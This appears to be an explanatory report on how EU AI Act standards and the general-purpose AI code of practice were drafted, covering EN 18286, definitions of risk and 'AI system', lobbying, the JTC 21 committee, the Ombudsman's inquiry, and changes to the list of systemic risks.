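The management approach also has an innocent explanation. AI systems vary so much that a single product test for all of them would be hard to write, while almost any organisation can keep records, assign responsibilities and review its own work. Companies may have liked this approach because it was practical, because it let them set the hard limits themselves, or both.

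### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for showing compliance. International companies stood to gain if the EU accepted it, because they could then have used one certificate in Europe and elsewhere.

The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in how the standard and the AI Act understand risk and in the aims of their management systems. The Commission disclosed this in its reply to a transparency inquiry that later led to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

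The reply gives no example, but the hiring tool shows why the difference matters. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If the EU had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, a company that gave priority to its server failures could have claimed that presumption. A regulator would then have had to prove that the company's management system fell short of the law.

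The Commission was arguably too strict, since ISO/IEC 42001 does require some attention to the people affected. European standards bodies are allowed to adapt international standards, and they could have added stricter clauses to this one. They did something close to that by reusing parts of ISO/IEC 42001 in a new document with a different purpose.

The decision differs from the EU's tobacco law, which simply named ISO's test method. With ISO/IEC 42001, officials compared the standard's meaning of risk with the law's before giving the standard any legal effect.

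### The European replacement

The replacement is EN 18286, a quality management standard from JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft sent to national bodies for enquiry, defines risk in almost the same words as the Act.

That definition would protect rejected job applicants only if "harm" were defined to include unfair rejection. In Guide 51, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Losing a fair chance of a job is none of these, so the 200 unfair rejections might not count as harm. The European draft adds interference with fundamental rights, and notes that harm can be psychological, societal or economic.

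The draft also lists what to consider when judging how severe a risk to fundamental rights is:

- the nature and strength of the harm
- how many people it affects
- whether anyone can put it right
- whether the people at risk are under 18 or otherwise especially exposed

For the hiring tool, the number of people affected and the difficulty of correcting the harm would both count heavily, since most of the 200 people never learn what happened. But the draft does not require a numerical measure of severity, so two companies with identical tools could reach different conclusions, and a company that wanted a low rating could argue for one.

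JTC 21 changed the meaning of "quality" in a similar way. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. A hiring tool's customers are employers, who may be satisfied with it even if it harms applicants. In the European draft, quality means meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

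The draft retains traces of the ISO approach, and several of its clauses are marked as modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. Under Clause 6.1, providers are to deal with risks that might stop the quality management system from achieving its intended results, which is close to ISO's "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Clause 8.1 covers the risks of the AI system itself. A note cautions against confusing the two kinds of risk, but the draft's only definition of risk fits Clause 8.1 much better.

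CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in mid-2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Companies that follow it can now claim the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 it covers.

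The quality management standard is the only harmonised standard for the Act so far, according to an October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Its draft took its definition of risk from a companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for enquiry only in May. Providers therefore have an approved standard for managing quality, but not yet one for assessing the risks of an AI system. Under 2026 amendments to the Act, its requirements for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses do not apply until 2 December 2027.

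### How the definition of "AI system" changed

Either meaning of risk matters under the Act only if a product counts as an AI system. The Commission's April 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that used a technique listed in an annex and produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The list included machine learning, logic-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical methods.

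Apart from the list, this resembled a 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. ISO/IEC 22989 similarly describes an engineered system that generates outputs for objectives that people define. The table shows later changes to the EU definition and the explanation that best fits each one.

| Text | What counts as an AI system | Change | Best explanation |
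|---|---|---|---|
| Council position, December 2022 | Systems with some autonomy that infer how to reach objectives through machine learning or logic-based methods | Narrower | Technical criticism, possibly with lobbying |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Machine-based systems with varying autonomy, whatever the technique | Wider | OECD alignment |
| Final Act, 2024 | As in Parliament's text, but the system must also infer how to generate its outputs | Somewhat narrower | OECD alignment |
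| Commission guidelines, February 2025 | As in the Act, but without some simple data processing and prediction | Narrower in practice | Technical criticism, possibly with lobbying |

The case for OECD alignment is strongest for the final text of the Act. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act. The Act repeats 29 consecutive words of the revised definition, from the system's "explicit or implicit objectives" to its influence on "physical or virtual environments". The recitals also give alignment with international organisations as an aim.

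Parliament may also have influenced the OECD, since it used the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in June 2023, before the OECD did. The phrase widened the definition. Under the 2021 proposal, a developer could have argued that its model was not covered because nobody had defined the objectives it picked up in training, but the final wording rules out that argument.

Alignment with the OECD explains where the wording came from, but not why the OECD chose it. Business and trade unions each have an official advisory committee at the OECD, so companies had a chance to influence the wording there that a study limited to Brussels would miss.

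### Did lobbying narrow it?

The main accusation comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying and brought the complaint behind the Ombudsman's inquiry. Its paper *The lobbying ghost in the machine* argues that big technology companies weakened the Act, and mentions that EU institutions narrowed the definition of AI systems. The group published it before the final negotiations, so it could not assess the definition that became law.

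There is strong evidence that industry had access to EU policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI by mid-October that year, 185 of them with industry. During the final negotiations, Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set the three institutions' texts side by side and added its own wording for dozens of provisions.

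However, the documented demands do not closely match the changes to the definition. Most concern foundation models, which developers can adapt to many uses. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable of these models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt foundation models that were not on the market. These proposals would have spared the companies some duties without altering what counts as an AI system. Google's and Microsoft's papers also date from 2023, after the Council had narrowed the definition.

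Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". That position is compatible with dropping a list of techniques, as Parliament did three months later. But Parliament's version covered more systems than the Council's, and Microsoft's main aim seems to have been to move duties from developers of general models to the businesses that use them.

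The largest AI developers also had little to gain from the Council's change, because their main products use machine learning, which every version of the definition covered. Dropping statistical methods helped banks, insurers and makers of conventional software more, since they might otherwise have had to treat old scoring formulas as AI. If lobbying explains the Council's text, it more likely came from those industries than from OpenAI or Google.

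The technical objection to the 2021 list was sound. Read literally, the list could cover a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to past sales and predicts next month's. The Council said it wanted to distinguish AI from simpler software, which is enough to explain the change. That argument would also have been convenient for a bank, so its merits do not rule out lobbying.

### What the guidelines left out

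The Commission's 2025 guidelines changed the definition used in practice without amending the Act. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but companies and national regulators are likely to rely on them until it rules. As with the boiler clause, an official interpretation can matter as much as the text. The Commission did, however, publish its interpretation under its own name, after a public consultation.

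Suppose a hiring tool rejects anyone with less than three years' experience because an employee wrote that rule. The 2021 proposal might have covered the tool as a basic expert system, but the final Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A hiring tool that uses a neural network trained on past applications is an AI system under every version of the definition.

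The difficult case is a tool that scores applicants with a simple formula fitted to past hiring decisions. Like a neural network, it learns from data and can reproduce an employer's old prejudices. The final Act seems to cover it, because the tool infers from past decisions how to score new applicants. But the guidelines exclude some uses of established methods such as linear and logistic regression, which are common ways to fit such a formula. According to the guidelines, these methods can infer but do little more than basic data processing.

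That exclusion is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on inference. The passage is about speeding up or approximating mathematical optimisation, so it probably does not exempt a tool that scores people. But a tool that is not an AI system cannot be a high-risk one, whatever its effect on applicants, so a supplier of a regression-based hiring tool still has a reason to read the passage broadly.

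ISO's vocabulary supports the opposite conclusion. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of "inference" from ISO/IEC 22989, which describes it as reasoning from known premises to conclusions and allows a premise to be a rule. Under that definition, even the employee's three-year cutoff involves inference, because applying it means reasoning from a rule and an applicant's two years of experience to a rejection. The Act prevails over any standard, but a small supplier who consulted only the draft might conclude that the cutoff was an AI system and do a lot of paperwork that the law does not require.

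## The European committee writing standards for high-risk AI

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) wrote the draft quality management standard that borrowed ISO's meaning of "inference". CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and Danish Standards runs its secretariat. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two organisations for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out ETSI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025), this was reportedly because the Commission thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

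Earlier harmonised standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire, which a laboratory can test. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for showing compliance with fundamental rights. There is no comparable laboratory test for how much bias in a hiring tool is too much.

JTC 21 has five working groups. Working Group 1 handles strategy and hosts a task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs. Working Group 2 drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure a provider uses to show that its system meets the Act. The convenor of Working Group 2 comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. National delegations make the strategic decisions at plenary meetings.

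### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. The drafts were far from ready in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. In June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research.

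In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work, partly by letting drafts that pass enquiry skip the formal vote. The European Commission said in early 2026 that it was still concerned about the delay. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but had no plans to write common specifications in place of the standards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, cites late standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. It postponed the requirements for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

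In late October 2026, JTC 21 was still developing all the standards except the one on quality management, which had taken about a year to get from enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management standard, which entered its enquiry in May 2026, would be cited about seven months before the rules for hiring tools apply, and a standard that enters its enquiry in 2027 would be cited after those rules apply.

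When legislators reopened the Act, they also narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, and the amending regulation limits the term to systems whose intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A vision system that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near would still count, but one that only checks the arm's work for scratches would not.

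The stated reason makes sense, since the old wording could have covered harmless software. But the company that has to meet the requirements also decides the purpose that determines whether they apply. The regulation mentions stakeholder consultations but doesn't link any of them to this change, so it is not evidence of who wanted the new wording.

### What the confidentiality rules hide

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Participants can see a list on an online platform, but it shows only which national body appointed each expert.

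The code of conduct commits participants not to reveal others' identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted only the first half of this rule, which makes it look like a complete ban. But one of its sources, an anonymous expert from a non-profit organisation, read the rule almost that strictly and would not discuss who was on the committee. A separate rule restricts working documents to the participating bodies.

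Many experts still advertise their membership on LinkedIn despite these rules. The committee also has a public website and a newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. In autumn 2024 the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of several dozen work items, which he called highly unusual for a standards committee. Outsiders can therefore find out what the committee is discussing much more easily than they can find out who argued for which wording.

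In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Yet CEN and CENELEC put minutes on the platform after each meeting, and five officials from the Commission's AI Office had access to JTC 21's folders there. The Commission was in effect saying that it did not hold documents its officials could read on the platform. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of that answer but did not.

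### Two head counts

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list, so it made its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others had named in posts, and found a few more through conference profiles. The resulting list had 143 people.

| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
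| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, not itemised | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 78 people on the list, or 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for US ones. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. Those eleven people make up about 8% of the list. Huawei had another four. The count supports the claim that business had a majority, but showing that "Big Tech" dominates the committee would require evidence of what those companies' employees do there.

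The European Commission has given two answers about the balance of interests. In January 2025, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and put the number of registered experts at more than 200. In March, the task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire. Citing the results, the Commission told the Ombudsman in 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the number of replies or the size of each group, and the full results are on the restricted platform.

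The committee may have changed between the two counts, or they could describe the same people. A consultant with a one-person firm might well choose "independent" on a questionnaire. If Corporate Europe Observatory's 24 consultants count as independents, 89 of the people on its list, or 62%, are not from companies. So whether business has a majority depends on how one classifies the consultants, whose clients nobody has to disclose.

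Both methods could also miss some kinds of people more than others. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online. People who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. If the committee had exactly 200 experts, including all 143 on the list, companies and consultancies could have made up between 39% and 68% of the total, depending on who the other 57 were.

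Even an accurate count of members would not show who writes the standards. An anonymous officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. If that is typical, who employs those few writers matters far more than who employs the members as a whole.

### The committees behind the votes

The national committees that decide how each country votes are easier to study, because a few publish lists of their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French committee, with several participants from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM. Academics and researchers made up 18% and civil society 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. Industry had over half of the British committee's 89 seats, while civil society had two.

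The French figures matter more than the British ones because the EEA count can decide the result on its own, and the United Kingdom has no vote in it.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, so they could not simply vote as Microsoft wanted, but they could have some influence on how that position came across. One anonymous JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

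Companies have also helped to pay for meetings. Microsoft co-hosted the February 2024 plenary in its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the November plenary in Turin. The Commission said that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin, in Bath. Hosting a meeting brings goodwill and some access, but nobody has linked either company's support to a change in a draft.

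### One line manager, seven countries

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people who work on European AI standards, several of them anonymously. The interviewees described how a large company can gain more influence than its head count alone would give it. The article reproduces no minutes, contracts or drafts to confirm these accounts, so their credibility depends on who gave them and how specific they were.

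The best-supported account concerns companies with staff in several delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager".

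Speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country, so a convenor who hears speakers from seven countries agree may not know that they all work for the same employer. This could distort the convenor's judgement of consensus. However, colleagues may agree because they have seen the same technical problem. A list of employers would let the convenor treat the seven as one interested party and still consider their argument.

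The evidence that large companies secretly pay consultants to represent them is weaker. It is well established that consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, and Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee. Unnamed sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office, but no source named a client or a consultant who had done this.

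Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, and that a company with an existing internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Shrishak gave no example of a clause that began this way. Researchers could look for one by comparing companies' policies with the earliest working drafts, if CEN and CENELEC released those drafts.

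### Clauses with a traceable origin

Some wording came to JTC 21 through ISO and IEC. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory identified editors for seven of those ISO/IEC standards. Six had editors who worked for companies, including two with editors from Microsoft and one with an editor from IBM. The Observatory also identified employers that SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, omits from its list of officers. The chair worked for Huawei's research arm, and some working-group convenors worked for Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA.

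The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission later judged unsuitable for the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also the editor for the matching work in JTC 21. An anonymous expert active in both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it in Europe. According to Hallensleben, the objection was that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products.

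According to the anonymous expert, the two sides agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The expert also said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 considered using it under a law, and that the definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. Large companies had a clear interest in reusing an international standard and good access to the people drafting the text, but the European definition of risk still moved away from the one they reportedly wanted.

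They did not lose everything, because companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system to the Act's obligations, according to BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*. The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted delays to keep the work at ISO. That would fit their interests, and the later postponement of the Act gave providers another 16 months without the high-risk duties. But smaller companies also needed the standards, and a serious disagreement about whether a text fits the law would have taken time to resolve whatever the companies' motives.

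After many definitions in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC named the source and described some smaller changes JTC 21 had made.

| Term | Source | JTC 21's change | Effect on the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | ISO/IEC | Removed needs that are only "generally implied" | Narrower |
| Documented information | ISO/IEC | No longer limited to information that an organisation is required to control | Wider |
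| Interested party | ISO/IEC | Added notes on affected people and on bodies that enforce fundamental rights | More explicit |
| Substantial modification | AI Act | Refers to all applicable regulatory requirements, not one section of the Act | Wider |
| AI system | AI Act | Replaced "may" with "can" and added a note | Same |

The change to the definition of "requirement" most obviously helps companies. If rejected job applicants expect an explanation that no law or document promises them, a critic could argue under ISO's wording that their expectation is generally implied and therefore a requirement. The draft's wording, "stated and obligatory", rules out that argument. It also makes a small provider's obligations much clearer, which is a good reason for the change in a standard with legal effects.

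The changes to "documented information" and "substantial modification" instead add to companies' duties. For instance, if an update to a hiring tool caused it to break a data protection rule, the update could count as a substantial modification under the draft, even if the tool still met the section of the AI Act that the original definition mentions. Overall, these edits do not look like a steady effort to lighten companies' duties. The source notes identify the earlier documents but not who proposed each change, so none of the changes can be traced to a company.

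### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up the committee's minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

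European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members. She relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court said that the Commission monitors the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified public access to the standards requested in that case.

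Anjinho found these judgments difficult to reconcile with the Commission's January 2025 statement that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. In its reply to her of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the results, but still maintained that the technical content was for the standards bodies to decide.

### The Commission's case

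The Commission argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also described an unusual amount of official involvement. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could explain the law and warn of problems but not vote or draft. Ernst & Young had helped the Commission assess drafts of earlier standards, but the firm also takes part in JTC 21, so the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it would not use the firm for the AI standards. Commission staff now do the assessment.

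Those staff use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC to assess, among other things, whether a standard is coherent with EU law, leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and contains tests that others can reproduce. If a standard fails, the Commission can refuse to cite it in the Official Journal. Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

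Public-interest groups also have a real presence. ETUC takes part in several working groups and ANEC has experts in all of them, partly with EU grants, but these groups cannot vote. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work. Other participants include the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Several civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference.

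The refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the Commission's review can stop a definition that conflicts with the law, but the review is less suited to catching a convenient choice between two arguably lawful options. The hiring tool from the earlier example wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applicants, all of whom had been off work through illness. If a standard capped wrongful rejections at 5% of all applicants, the tool would pass at 2%. If the standard applied the same cap to each group, and 1,000 of the applicants had been off work through illness, the tool would fail because it wrongly rejects 20% of that group.

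A careful reviewer might well object to the first version, but would be better able to do so after learning from the minutes, for example, that an earlier draft had included the test for each group and that three suppliers of hiring tools had argued against it.

The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that requirement to JTC 21 would exclude people from companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. This is a good argument against requiring experts to be free of conflicts, but not against a rule that only made them name their employers and clients, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

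It also argued that the public interest in access begins when the Official Journal cites a standard, because a draft has no legal effect. It said that releasing working documents before then would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The distinction between drafts and cited standards has a legal basis, but it means that the public gets a right to read the text only after the wording is settled. The enquiry comes earlier, but commenters cannot see which alternatives the working group rejected.

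### No maladministration

In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had explained how it monitored the committee and what was being done to make it inclusive, but she still had doubts about the secrecy of the agendas, minutes and membership. The Court had not decided whether the public interest in reading finished standards extends to documents about how they were written. Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had the legal means to require more openness.

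In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of their work was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

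The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not failed in its duties. The inquiry did not determine whether a company shaped a definition in JTC 21, because it examined the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission had described the standards bodies' rules of procedure as "internal matters" in its reply.

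## The EU code of practice and the list of systemic risks

The standards from CEN and CENELEC cover high-risk AI systems. The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many uses, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. No harmonised standard exists for these models yet, so their providers can show that they comply by using a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

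The strictest rules apply to the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. Providers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that are specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

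That definition does not name any particular risk. The code does, so its list largely decides what providers test for.

Companies had wanted this kind of arrangement. SOMO, a research group critical of large companies, describes in *Innovation or irrelevance* how France, Germany and Italy came to favour self-regulation for these models after heavy lobbying. In December 2023, EU negotiators weakened most of the binding duties and left important details to a voluntary code, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, published on 30 April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl.

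### Thirteen authors and no ballot

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code. The experts, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired or vice-chaired four working groups. The Commission's AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interests at stake. About 1,000 people took part in plenary meetings and workshops. The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

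Participation was free, and participants held no formal vote. A company could not pack a meeting, as the steel companies did in 1980, or place employees in several national delegations. The 13 experts could reject any comment, even one from a large company. To influence the experts, a company needed access to them, good arguments or something they wanted.

The chairs wanted the main developers to sign the code, which would be of little use without them. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if they stayed out, and thought the drafters would concede just enough to get companies to sign. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. The threat not to sign had limited force, because a company that refused would still have to obey the Act.

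The Commission could largely decide how to draft the code. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) points out that EU legislation regulates how standards bodies work but not how codes of practice are drafted. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the AI Act itself favoured the companies by giving model providers a leading role and other groups a supporting one.

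### Workshops for the companies

Providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that nearly half of those invited were US companies, 15 in all, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral AI also attended. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said the organisers never circulated the minutes, despite committing to do so.

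The other participants attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said the organisers told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

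In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a company can explain a technical objection much better in a small workshop with the chairs than by submitting a question for other participants to vote on.

The Commission also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. According to insiders, the three organisations prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised comments for the drafters. Each round drew more than 300 submissions, so the summaries could easily affect which arguments the chairs noticed.

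All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone was helping Microsoft introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large AI providers, and the think tank's corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that a consultant left out or distorted a comment.

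### The list, draft by draft

The first draft, from late 2024, listed six types of systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, listed five in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December 2024 and four in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. The final list is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

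| Text | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy, child abuse material and other rights harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the compulsory list, if "large-scale" and "illegal" | Signatories "commit to considering" them |
| Third draft | Cyberattacks; CBRN attacks or accidents; manipulation; loss of control | An example of a risk "for potential consideration" | Also "for potential consideration" |
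| Final text | The same four | Signatories must draw on it when listing possible risks | Signatories must draw on these too |

For each risk on the compulsory list, a provider must develop scenarios, gather outside evidence, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it is not.

The final text adds a step before the full assessment for risks that aren't on the compulsory list. The provider lists possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, and analyses whether each is systemic. Only those it identifies as systemic go through the full assessment.

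Suppose 500 employers use hiring tools built on the same model, and each tool rejects 200 qualified women a year because of their sex, for a total of 100,000 unfair rejections. Under the second draft, the provider would have had to assess this kind of risk in full. Under the final text, it could accept that the harm is large and widespread but argue that the risk is not "specific" to advanced capabilities, because an older, weaker model would have the same bias. The provider could then end its assessment of that risk.

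The chairs removed the label for the optional tier, but signatories must still assess four risks in every case and can rule out the others. The final text therefore still distinguishes between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcomed it because, in their view, it no longer does. The final text is stronger than the third draft on discrimination, which providers must now at least consider. The chairs also added a model's capacity to cause persistent and serious violations of fundamental rights to the possible sources of systemic risk.

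The wording of the four remaining risks changed as well. The third draft defined manipulation as distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant large-scale harm, and explicitly included large-scale fraud. The final definition requires "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" and does not mention fraud. A provider could more easily argue that this definition does not cover a model that helps swindlers deceive pensioners one at a time.

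The definition of "loss of control" arguably became wider. The third draft covered an inability to control a model only if this might lead to large-scale threats or other systemic risks. The final definition drops that condition and covers people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". No published company request matches either change.

### Two lobby papers with the same wording

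The strongest evidence of company influence concerns discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. The third draft made that change.

The matching text suggests that the companies coordinated, or at least worked from a common source such as a trade association's draft. The change spared them a full assessment, so they had a clear reason to want it, and they had access to the chairs in the workshops. The chairs published both drafts, so the change is easy to date. This is much better evidence than exists for most of JTC 21's definitions.

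This still does not prove that the papers caused the change. They were addressed to governments, and the investigation does not show whether the chairs read them or heard the same request in a workshop, or how many of the 336 submissions on the second draft made the same point. The chairs had no financial stake in the outcome, so the companies would have had to persuade them or make them worry about losing signatures.

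The chairs gave a legal reason in the third draft, saying they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but better handled by other laws or by the Act's rules for AI systems.

The first part of this argument has a basis in the Act, which defines systemic risk in terms of a model's capabilities. The risk of a model helping someone build a biological weapon depends on advanced capabilities, because a weak model cannot give much help, but even a weak model can discriminate. The second draft had also described discrimination as a risk from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, rather than from its capabilities. That left the entry open to a legal objection, whoever raised it.

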